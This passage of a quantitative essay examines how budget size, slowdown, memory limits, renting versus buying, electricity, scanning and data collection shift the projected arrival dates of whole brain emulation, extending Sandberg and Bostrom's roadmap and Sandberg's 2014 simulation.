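In Sandberg's 2014 model, the budget of $1 million to $1 billion covers only computing, not scanning or electricity. Sandberg also assumed that every emulation runs in real time. With the same budget, changing these assumptions would change the projected date, sometimes by decades.

### Running slowly

Suppose the computer takes s seconds to simulate one second. It then needs only C/s FLOPS, and the conversion formula becomes

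t = t₀ + D × log₁₀( C / (s × p₀ × B) ).

Since s multiplies B, running the emulation a thousand times slower brings the date forward as much as spending a thousand times more. Either change moves the date three decade times earlier, or 19.1 years on the roadmap's commodity trend. A sponsor with $1 million who accepts a thousandth of normal speed could therefore afford the processing for level 5 in 2049, the same year as a sponsor who spends $1 billion and requires real-time speed. Sandberg noted that slower projects could succeed earlier, but he didn't model them.

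Neuroscientists already accept this kind of delay. Most of the simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than real time. One from 2006, with 22 million neurons of six compartments each, took 99 minutes to simulate one second. Researchers usually made the model as large as the computer allowed and stopped after a few simulated seconds, long enough to compare the results with laboratory recordings.

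An emulated person would have to run for much longer:

| Simulated time | Clock time at a thousandth of normal speed | What a tester could observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | A reaction to a picture |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | The answer to a question |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | Whether a new memory begins to last |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | A night's sleep |
| 3 months | 250 years | Relearning how to move |

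The last row comes from a problem that Sandberg and Bostrom raise. The spinal cord holds some learned control of the body, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. An emulation attached to a generic spinal cord might need months of simulated time to adapt, like a patient in rehabilitation, and its simulated body would be more or less paralysed until then.

A thousandfold slowdown would be good enough to show that the method works, at least over seconds and minutes. It would be useless for a job and nearly useless for conversation, because a ten-second question would have to last almost three hours for the emulation to hear it at a normal pace. The emulation would also need a virtual environment slowed by the same factor, but this would cost little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment needs several hundred teraflops in real time, so at a thousandth of the speed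 it would need less than one teraflop.

Running an emulation more slowly doesn't make simulated time cheaper. A million-dollar computer that lasts three years and runs a thousand times slower than real time would produce 26 hours of simulated life, at about $38,000 an hour. A billion-dollar computer that lasts as long and runs in real time would cost the same per simulated hour. Accepting a slowdown therefore brings forward the first emulation, but not the date when emulations compete with human workers.

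A run can also be too long to be worth starting now. If hardware improves tenfold every D = 5.8 years, waiting w years for a faster machine shortens the run by a factor of 10^(w/D). The total time spent waiting and running is smallest when the run itself lasts D/2.3 years, or about two and a half. At a thousandth of normal speed, a run of that length simulates 22 hours of life. A sponsor who wants to simulate more than that, and can buy only one computer, would finish sooner by waiting.

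### The least memory that will do

The computer has to hold every synapse in memory, even when the emulation runs slowly or is paused. Sandberg and Bostrom put the memory needed at 8,000 terabytes for level 4 and 10,000 for level 5. The 2026 forum estimate is lower, at 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes, mainly because it is based on 170 trillion synapses, while the roadmap allows for 1,000 trillion.

The next table shows how much difference this makes with today's AI chips. It compares the number of H100s each level needs for real-time arithmetic with the number needed just to hold the model in memory. The figures use the chip's peak 32-bit speed of 67 teraflops, its 80 gigabytes of memory and the price of $35,000 per chip derived from Colossus.

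| Level | H100s for real-time arithmetic | H100s to hold the model | Slowdown beyond which nothing more is saved | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15,000 | 100,000 | None | $3.5 billion |
| 5 | 150 million | 125,000 | 1,200 | $4.4 billion |
| 6 | 150 billion | 12.5 million | 12,000 | $440 billion |

At level 4, a computer with enough memory to hold the model is already more than fast enough to run it in real time, so running it slowly saves no money. The forum estimate of 3 to 5 petabytes lowers the minimum cost to between $1.3 billion and $2.2 billion.

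Running the emulation slower than real time helps most at level 5. Accepting a 1,200-fold slowdown cuts the price from $5.2 trillion to $4.4 billion, which is less than the estimated cost of Colossus. If all 200,000 chips in Colossus were H100s running at peak speed, the cluster could in principle run the roadmap's level 5 brain about 750 times slower than real time. At the 1 or 2% of peak speed that recent brain simulations have reached, one simulated second would take between 10 and 21 hours.

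The memory requirement also undermines the projection for a million-dollar budget. Memory is not an obstacle in the roadmap's tables, because Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy 10,000 terabytes by 2019. But a million dollars' worth of H100s is 28 chips with 2.3 terabytes between them, which is too little to hold a level 5 brain at any speed.

However, the minimum is a fixed number of bytes, and the price per byte depends on the kind of memory. The memory on an AI chip is fast and expensive. A very slow emulation could keep most of its synapses in cheaper server memory or even on disks, so a sponsor willing to accept slow speed does save some money.

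In the price records that Sandberg and Bostrom collected, disk space per dollar grew tenfold every 3.5 years, but disk access times took 29 years to improve tenfold. They warned that reading and updating everything in storage would therefore take longer and longer. They suggested that emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory. That design would remove much of the saving from cheaper disk space.

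### Owning the machine or renting it

The forum estimate uses a cloud price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that rate, a month's rental of 20,000 chips, its central figure, costs $29 million. Buying the same chips, with their share of the networking, costs about $700 million.

Buying the computer costs 24 times as much as renting it for a month. For a sponsor who needs only a month, renting therefore has the same effect as multiplying the budget by 24, or as waiting eight years at the rate of improvement that Epoch AI measured. A month of simulation in real time is more than anyone would need for a first demonstration.

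An owner also has to pay for electricity. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus drew about 300 megawatts when it had 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. At that rate, 20,000 chips draw 30 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million human brains. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, the electricity costs about $1.8 million a month, which is small compared with the price of the chips. If we count electricity but not staff, buying becomes cheaper than renting after a little over two years.

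The $2 hourly rate may be too low for an order this large. The chips have to be in one cluster with fast links between them, and a provider might not rent out 20,000 of them for only a month. A year's contract at the same rate would cost $350 million, half the purchase price, and would bring the projected date forward by less than two years compared with buying the chips.

Renting also removes the argument for running slowly, and a sponsor who rents should want the emulation to run as fast as the cluster allows. The provider charges by the hour, and the emulation's memory needs determine the number of chips, so running at a tenth of normal speed costs ten times as much per simulated hour.

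### Electricity for the finer levels

The power bill is modest only because those 20,000 chips run a fairly simple model. Running level 5 in real time would take 150 million H100s drawing 225 gigawatts, about 6% of the world's electricity, and the power alone would cost $18 million an hour. Level 6 would need a thousand times more power, roughly 60 times what the world generates. Slowing the emulation down would spread out the electricity use without reducing the total, so each simulated hour at level 5 would still cost $18 million.

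Sandberg found the same problem in 2014 when he combined his arrival dates with projections of computer efficiency. In most of his scenarios the first emulation uses far more power than a brain, and in some it uses more electricity than the world produces. He thought energy could constrain early emulations, especially when computing is the last obstacle, but his model leaves this constraint out, so a project that can afford the chips goes ahead whatever the power costs.

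The worst cases may be unrealistic. Sandberg sampled the trends in price and energy efficiency independently, so some scenarios combine rapid progress in one with poor progress in the other. He thought the two would probably succeed or fail together in practice.

The assumed level of detail matters even more. The physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed in 2015 that a computer with the capability of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated that this implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at the average efficiency of the world's computers. He objected that choosing the number of operations first "will give you any answer you want". At the efficiency of Colossus, the same rate of operations would require about 9 gigawatts.

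### Scanning and tracing

Before an emulation can run, someone has to slice a brain, photograph the slices and trace the wiring. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom sketch a setup with 1,000 slicing machines working for three and a half years and 1,000 electron microscopes, each with 1,000 beams, working for almost four. They didn't price this equipment, but they named raw computing power and funding for large automated scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large-scale simulations.

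Better cost estimates exist for a mouse. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping methods, broke down the Wellcome Trust estimate mentioned earlier:

| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by software | $800 million | 2 years |
| Correcting the software's errors by hand | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* puts manual correction, called proofreading, at about 100,000 person-years. That works out at $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so the two figures are consistent. E11 Bio says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total, but that is true only at the top of the range. At the bottom, it is 86%. E11 Bio also has a stake in the claim because it is developing a way to avoid proofreading.

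Proofreading is the cost most likely to fall. According to Schons, PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program that Google Research released in 2025, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that reduction applied to the whole proofreading estimate, proofreading would cost between $90 million and $260 million, and the total for a mouse brain would fall to about $1.3 billion. Schons thinks newer methods could map a mouse brain in five years for about $100 million. One of them swells the tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes.

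Zanichelli and colleagues set $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as the threshold budgets at which a complete wiring diagram becomes realistic. To meet these budgets, the cost per neuron has to fall to about $14 for a mouse and $1.20 for a human. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

Schons reaches a similar figure of $100 billion for the first human map by multiplying the expected cost of a mouse map by 1,000, at current prices for microscopes and storage. He also expects the entire first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, which is consistent with that estimate only if scanning gets much cheaper before then.

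The forum estimate puts the cost of scanning a human brain at about $100 billion with electron microscopes and about $4 billion with faster light microscopes imaging swollen tissue. Nobody has yet achieved the resolution that tracing requires with those faster microscopes.

Storing the images is another large expense. A human scan produces about 10²¹ bytes, at least 100,000 times the size of the finished model. Even after hundredfold compression, storing the images in the cloud for a year would cost about $2.4 billion at the forum estimate's prices. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested processing each batch as it arrives and then deleting the images, but they worried about doing this with a human brain, since the scan destroys the brain and so can't be repeated.

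### Fitting and testing the model

A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds or how fast it recovers. Researchers have to set those values from recordings of living brains, and Schons considers this the central difficulty of the field. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain. The best recordings of a worm with 300 neurons cover about half of those neurons for a few minutes.

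This is also the hardest part to price. One project has spent more than $10 million since 2019 to record 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scan the same fish. Schons doubts that anyone will soon be able to do the same for a whole mammalian brain. He suggests inferring activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue instead, and expects that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data this method needs.

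Emulating learning adds to the cost because it requires measuring how synapses change over hours and days. In the forum estimate, a million laboratory measurements of these changes would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. The estimate leaves open how many would be enough. This may be a one-time expense, because the rules governing these changes are probably similar from one person to the next.

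Fitting and testing need computer time too. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended building a reference model in the finest possible detail and checking how far a simpler one can depart from it before the behaviour changes. Even for a small piece of brain, a sponsor would have to pay for a more detailed simulation than the final emulation will use. Engineers would also have to run the whole-brain model many times to find its faults. At a thousandth of normal speed, a hundred one-hour tests run one after another would take more than eleven years, so a sponsor who saved money by accepting a slow computer might lose time in testing.

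### A tenth of a billion dollars

For a mouse, the computer hardly affects the budget. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons needs about 20 graphics chips, which cost $700,000 in total at the Colossus price. The wiring diagram, at its $1 billion threshold, costs over a thousand times as much. For a human, the 20,000 chips cost $700 million, and the wiring diagram, at its $100 billion threshold, costs about 140 times as much.

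Suppose a government announces a billion-dollar emulation project and spends a tenth of the money on the computer, a slightly larger share than the Human Brain Project spent. A forecaster who enters the full billion as B gets a date one decade time too early. At Epoch AI's rate, the error is 5.8 years. On the roadmap's commodity trend, correcting it moves level 5 from 2049 to 2055.

If a billion-dollar project spends a tenth of its money on computing, the projected date on the supercomputer trend moves from 2030 to 2033, which happens to be the year the roadmap printed for a budget of $1 million.

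These dates are based only on processing. If the project bought H100s, its $100 million would pay for about 2,900 of them, with 230 terabytes of memory. The model wouldn't fit, since even the forum estimate's low figure is 3,000 terabytes. The delay would depend on how quickly memory gets cheaper, which could be more slowly than FLOPS do. Renting 20,000 chips would avoid that problem, but $100 million would pay for only about three and a half months. The other $900 million would nearly pay for a mouse's wiring diagram at the threshold price, or would pay for less than 1% of a human's.

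## How many years the choice of budget is worth

Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion brings the projected date forward by 11 years on the roadmap's supercomputer trend, by 19 years on its commodity trend, and by about 17 years at the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. The table extends the calculation to budgets ranging from a household's to a superpower's.

| Change of budget | D = 3.7 years (supercomputers) | D = 6.4 years (commodity) | D = 5.8 years (Epoch AI) |
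|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $1 million | 11.1 | 19.1 | 17.4 |
| $1 million to $100 million | 7.4 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| $1 billion to $100 billion | 7.4 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| $1,000 to $100 billion | 29.6 | 50.9 | 46.4 |

Each entry is the decade time multiplied by the number of factors of ten between the two budgets. The commodity column uses the unrounded 6.36 years. The computing requirement and the starting price of hardware don't appear in the calculation because they delay both sponsors equally. A forecaster who has badly misjudged how much computing emulation requires can therefore still say how many years apart two sponsors will be, provided hardware keeps improving at a steady rate.

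The choice of budget shifts the projected date more when hardware improves slowly, because the alternative to paying a thousand times more now is to wait for the price of hardware to fall tenfold three times.

Slower hardware progress increases the number of years a larger budget saves, but it lengthens the whole wait in the same proportion. In the roadmap's commodity forecast for level 5, the hardware a million dollars could buy in 2007 falls short by 9.6 factors of ten. A budget of a billion dollars removes three of them, which shortens the wait by 31% whether hardware takes four years or forty to improve tenfold.

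### Which decade time to use

Epoch AI's figure comes from only three years of sales. Price-performance grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the trend were fitted only to the earlier period, a budget a thousand times larger would bring the projected date forward by more than a century. If it were fitted only to the later period, the difference would be ten years. The confidence interval for the whole period gives roughly 14 to 22 years.

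Longer records mostly show slower progress. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to Epoch AI's hardware dataset and finds that the price of 16-bit computing speed fell by 30% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025 and found that speed per dollar rose by 40.8% a year at 16 bits and 31.3% at 32 bits. In an older Epoch AI analysis of graphics chips, the top models' speed per dollar doubled only every 2.95 years.

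| Trend | Years per tenfold gain | Years gained from $1 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| *To Store or To Regenerate?*, lowest precision each chip supports | 4.4 | 13 |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?*, 16-bit | 6.5 | 19 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 6.7 | 20 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 8.5 | 25 |
| Epoch AI, top graphics chips | 9.8 | 29 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory size | 27 | 80 |

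The 32-bit row gives a convenient rule of thumb. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, a budget a thousand times larger moves the projected date about 25 years earlier, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings.

Memory is the outlier, because bytes per dollar on these chips grew by only 9% a year before inflation. Allowing for inflation shortens the time for a tenfold gain from 27 years to about 21, but a thousandfold budget would still be worth more than 60 years, compared with the 14.4 that Sandberg and Bostrom expected. If an emulation has to keep all its synapses in this kind of memory, a small sponsor can't count on waiting for the price to fall. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the price of a chip also covers its processors, and a slow emulation could use cheaper kinds of storage.

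### Money against biological detail

Moving from level 4 to level 5 raises the processing requirement by a factor of 10,000, which is four tenfold increases in computing power per dollar. Those increases take 15 years on the supercomputer trend, 25 on the commodity trend and 23 at Epoch AI's rate. A sponsor who raises the budget from $1 million to $1 billion has to wait for only one of the four. A sponsor would need $10 billion to get a level 5 emulation on the date when $1 million would have bought level 4.

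Level 6 costs another 1,000 times more, so matching the level 4 date would take $10 trillion. The levels that most experts at the 2007 workshop favoured therefore spread the date over seven decade times, while budgets between $1 million and $1 billion spread it over three. Finding out how much biological detail emulation needs would narrow the range of dates more than finding out how much funding it will get.

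Sandberg and Bostrom argued that exact requirements were unnecessary, because a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years. A tenfold error in the budget likewise shifts the date by only about five years. This is a fair reason to accept rough numbers, but it doesn't extend to the choice of level, which can put the budget off by several factors of ten.

### Budgets that grow

So far the budget has stayed fixed while hardware improved. Suppose instead that the most a sponsor will spend rises tenfold every E years. After t years, hardware has improved by a factor of 10^(t/D) and the budget has grown by a factor of 10^(t/E). Multiplying them adds the exponents:

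10^(t/D) × 10^(t/E) = 10^(t × (1/D + 1/E)).

The combined decade time therefore follows from

1/D_total = 1/D + 1/E.

With D = 6.4 and E = 10, the right-hand side is 0.156 + 0.100 = 0.256, which makes D_total 3.9 years. That matches the roadmap's rate for the speed of the 500th-fastest supercomputer. The roadmap's commodity and supercomputer trends would therefore agree if supercomputer buyers had raised their spending by about 26% a year. This figure is only illustrative, because Sandberg and Bostrom had no series of supercomputer prices, and supercomputer hardware may also have become cheaper faster than ordinary computers did.

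Measured growth in spending varies widely with the buyer. The price of the fastest machine on the Top500 list rose sixfold between Roadrunner and El Capitan, which makes E about 21 years. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 machines and found that the hardware cost of the leading ones grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, E is 3.6 years.

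Performance grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, while cost grew 1.9-fold. Speed per dollar therefore improved by about 32% a year, and higher spending supplied about 70% of the performance growth on a logarithmic scale. If a forecaster extended the performance curve without looking at prices, most of the projected growth would come from assumed increases in spending. The cost figures are rough because Pilz and colleagues estimated many of them from chip counts, and their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

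A sponsor with $32 billion, the estimated price of the AI data centre in Abilene, would wait about 13 years for level 5 if its budget stayed fixed. If the budget grew 1.9-fold a year, the wait would be about five years, but the sponsor would then pay about $740 billion for one computer.

Such growth cannot continue indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate to a $200 billion machine in 2030 that draws 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and they expect power to be the main constraint. They also note that investors will keep paying only if AI earns enough to justify the expense. Even without those obstacles, a machine whose price kept growing at this rate would cost more than the annual output of the United States by about 2038.

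Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI states its budget assumptions explicitly. She assumed that the most anyone would spend on training a single AI model would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP, then grow with the economy. She also assumed that hardware price-performance would double about every two and a half years. Leaving out the improvements in algorithms that she also modelled, the amount of computing the largest budget could buy would grow tenfold every 3.7 years while spending was rising quickly, and every 7.5 years once spending reached 1% of GDP. Her subject was AI training, but an emulation forecast could use the same structure to show how much of its projected date depends on the budget.

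Robin Hanson was right to object that a fixed budget is unrealistic, but letting the budget grow with the economy doesn't change the projected dates much. If the economy grows by 3% a year and budgets keep pace, they rise about 4.4-fold in fifty years. According to the formula, that makes a date half a century away two to four years earlier.

Budgets can also shrink, which makes E negative. In Moravec's account of AI laboratories before 1990, the two terms roughly cancelled.

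### If hardware stops getting cheaper

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates the ceiling on price-performance. It multiplies the best energy efficiency its authors consider possible by the energy that a dollar buys, and spreads the result over a machine's ten-year life. The estimated ceiling is 10²³ operations per year for each dollar of hardware, compared with about 10¹⁸ today.

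That leaves another factor of 100,000. At the ceiling, a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, and the budget determines which emulations can ever run in real time. The last column assumes that the simulation runs at 1% of the machine's peak speed, which is close to what recent brain simulations have achieved.

| Budget | FLOPS at the ceiling | Finest level at peak speed | Finest level at 1% of peak |
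|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 3 |
| $1 million | 3 × 10²¹ | 4 | 4 |
| $100 million | 3 × 10²³ | 5 | 4 |
| $1 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 5 |
| $100 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 | 5 |

On these figures, a sponsor with a million dollars could never run a level 5 emulation in real time, though it could still run a slower one. The ceiling is very uncertain, and *GATE* warns that other bottlenecks may intervene before hardware reaches it.

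Sandberg and Bostrom also cite an older, lower estimate from a 2004 study of conventional chip technology, in which one dollar could eventually pay for 5 to 8 teraflops for a year. The study identified heat as the main obstacle for large parallel machines. At that price, a sponsor spending a billion dollars a year would fall just short of level 5. This limit applies only to conventional chips, and the roadmap discusses several technologies that might replace them.

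### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg's 2014 model draws a random budget and a random level of detail for each of 100,000 simulated futures. For each one, it fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical computer prices and finds the year, if any, when the budget would buy the required computing. It also picks a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning and interpretation starts. Scanning then takes about ten years on average, while the time needed for neuroscience varies much more.

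In the main run, the median arrival date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% fall before 2040. Changing the hardware data or the shape of the curve moves these results a long way:

| Hardware curve | Middle half of dates | Median | Never affordable | Computer arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, main dataset | 2053 to 2080 | 2064 | 20% | 56% |
| S-shaped, economist William Nordhaus's data | 2047 to 2074 | 2059 | 51% | 32% |
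| Plain exponential | 2101 to 2129 | 2115 | None | Most |

The exponential version gives the latest dates even though its curve never flattens. It follows the slower long-term trend, while the S-shaped curves reflect the faster progress after 2000. The two medians are 51 years apart, far more than the 11 to 19 years between the dates for the smallest and largest budgets in the model that uses the roadmap's trends.

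Nordhaus's data give an earlier median but a more pessimistic forecast, because the medians count only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. This excludes expensive scenarios, and the cheaper ones that remain tend to reach emulation sooner. If the scenarios without emulation counted as "never", the main median would move to about 2070, and the median with Nordhaus's data would be "never".

The shares in the last column also seem to describe only successful futures, since with Nordhaus's data they add up to 100% even though half of all futures fail. When failures are included, computing is the last obstacle or a permanent one in about 65% of futures in the main run and 67% with Nordhaus's data. The results from the two datasets are therefore close, despite the gap between 56% and 32%.

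Sandberg says the result is largely a combination of his own guesses and asks readers to take it with "a great deal of salt". The model is useful because anyone can change a guess and see how the result changes.

### What a random budget hides

Sandberg gives each tenfold range of budgets equal weight, so the median budget is about $32 million. Equal weighting is sensible for someone who doesn't know the right order of magnitude, but it affects the projected dates. If the program drew the dollar amount uniformly instead, the median would be about $500 million, and nine projects in ten would have more than $100 million. That change alone would bring a typical hardware-limited date forward by four to eight years on the roadmap's trends. Neither method is based on evidence about what sponsors will pay.

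The published results combine all the budgets, so a sponsor with a particular sum can't use them to find what date to expect. The median of 2064, for example, covers a mixture of laboratories and governments. Because the program picks the budget independently of everything else, it would be easy to separate the budget's effect by sorting the 100,000 simulated futures by budget and comparing the median date in the lowest-budget third with that in the highest. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

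The budget's effect would also be hard to see in the overall spread of dates, because the other inputs vary much more. A typical budget draw differs from the middle value by a factor of about seven, while moving one level up or down from electrophysiology changes the requirement by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000. The budget contributes only about 6% of the variation that these two inputs produce together, measured as variance in factors of ten. The hardware curves vary even more, with the middle 90% spanning 37 factors of ten in computing per dollar by 2100.

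So the budget can look unimportant in the simulation even when changing it would move a sponsor's projected date by more than a decade. The spread of the results reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about all the inputs together, but a sponsor deciding how much to spend needs to know how the date changes when only the budget changes.

### When more computer money changes nothing

A larger computer budget brings emulation forward only while the computer is the last requirement to be met. Suppose that scanning is ready in 2050 and neuroscience in 2060. On the roadmap's commodity trend, a million-dollar sponsor can afford a level 5 computer in 2068 and a billion-dollar sponsor in 2049. The billion-dollar sponsor must still wait for neuroscience until 2060, so the extra money brings emulation forward by eight years instead of 19. A sponsor with about $20 million could also have an emulation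 in 2060, so the other $980 million would not change the date.

On the supercomputer trend, even a sponsor with a million dollars could buy a fast enough computer by 2041, but would then have to wait 19 years for the neuroscience. Hardware would keep getting cheaper during the wait, so by 2060 a million dollars would buy enough for more than 100,000 emulations, at about $9 each. A larger budget would therefore let the sponsor emulate more people, but not any sooner.

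Sandberg defines the "overshoot" as the number of emulations that $1 million buys when emulation first becomes possible. When the computer is the last step, the overshoot lies between 0.001 and 1, because the first project spends between $1 billion and $1 million on a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience is last, the most common values are below 1,000, but a quarter of cases reach several billion or more and a tenth reach 10¹⁶. The largest values come from scenarios in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg isn't sure how plausible these scenarios are, and they also depend on extreme hardware curves.

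### Whether data will be the slower step

In the main run, the computer is the last step in 56% of successful futures, neuroscience in 35%, and scanning in 8%. In their 2025 report, however, Zanichelli and colleagues call the shortage of data a more fundamental limitation than hardware.

Researchers very rarely have both the wiring diagram and activity recordings from the same brain. Even when they do, the wiring diagram often lacks the molecular detail needed to set the model's parameters. The recordings may not be enough either, because different parameter settings can produce the same activity. Researchers can tell these settings apart by switching particular neurons on or off and observing the response, but that adds another large experiment to the project.

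Neural recording has improved, but not quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that its effective data rate has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every eight and a half years. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, without distinguishing individual spikes. Going from there to the 86 billion neurons in a human brain requires an increase of 4.9 factors of ten, which would take until about 2067 at the same pace. This extrapolation is crude and does not account for whether anyone would agree to have every neuron in their brain recorded.

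At the H100's 32-bit speed, the computer for a level 5 emulation would cost $5.2 trillion today. If price-performance grows at Epoch AI's rate, that computer becomes affordable in about 2046 for a sponsor with the roadmap's billion dollars and in about 2064 for one with its million. Both dates come before 2067, when the recordings would be complete. The gap is wider at level 4, where a billion-dollar project may already be able to afford the computer. Only at level 6 would the million-dollar sponsor have to wait for the computer after the recordings were complete, until about 2081.

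Zanichelli and colleagues, like Schons, hope to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry instead of recording them all. If such methods work, the data could be available long before 2067, and the computer would again be the last requirement met for level 5 on a modest budget. Otherwise, there would be no complete model to run, even on a $100 billion computer.

The 2014 model makes that second outcome less likely than the 2025 report does. Sandberg assumed that the interpretation problem has a solution and that serious work on it would begin within thirty years. He noted that this is partly why emulation tends to arrive earlier in scenarios limited by scanning or neuroscience than in those limited by hardware. A longer delay in neuroscience would make later dates more common and the computer budget less important.

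The steps aren't fully independent, however. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that interpreting the scans also takes a great deal of computing, and researchers need more to fit the model to recordings. A sponsor with a large computer could start that work sooner. Extra computing could therefore shorten the neuroscience somewhat even when neuroscience is the last step, though it can't supply missing measurements.
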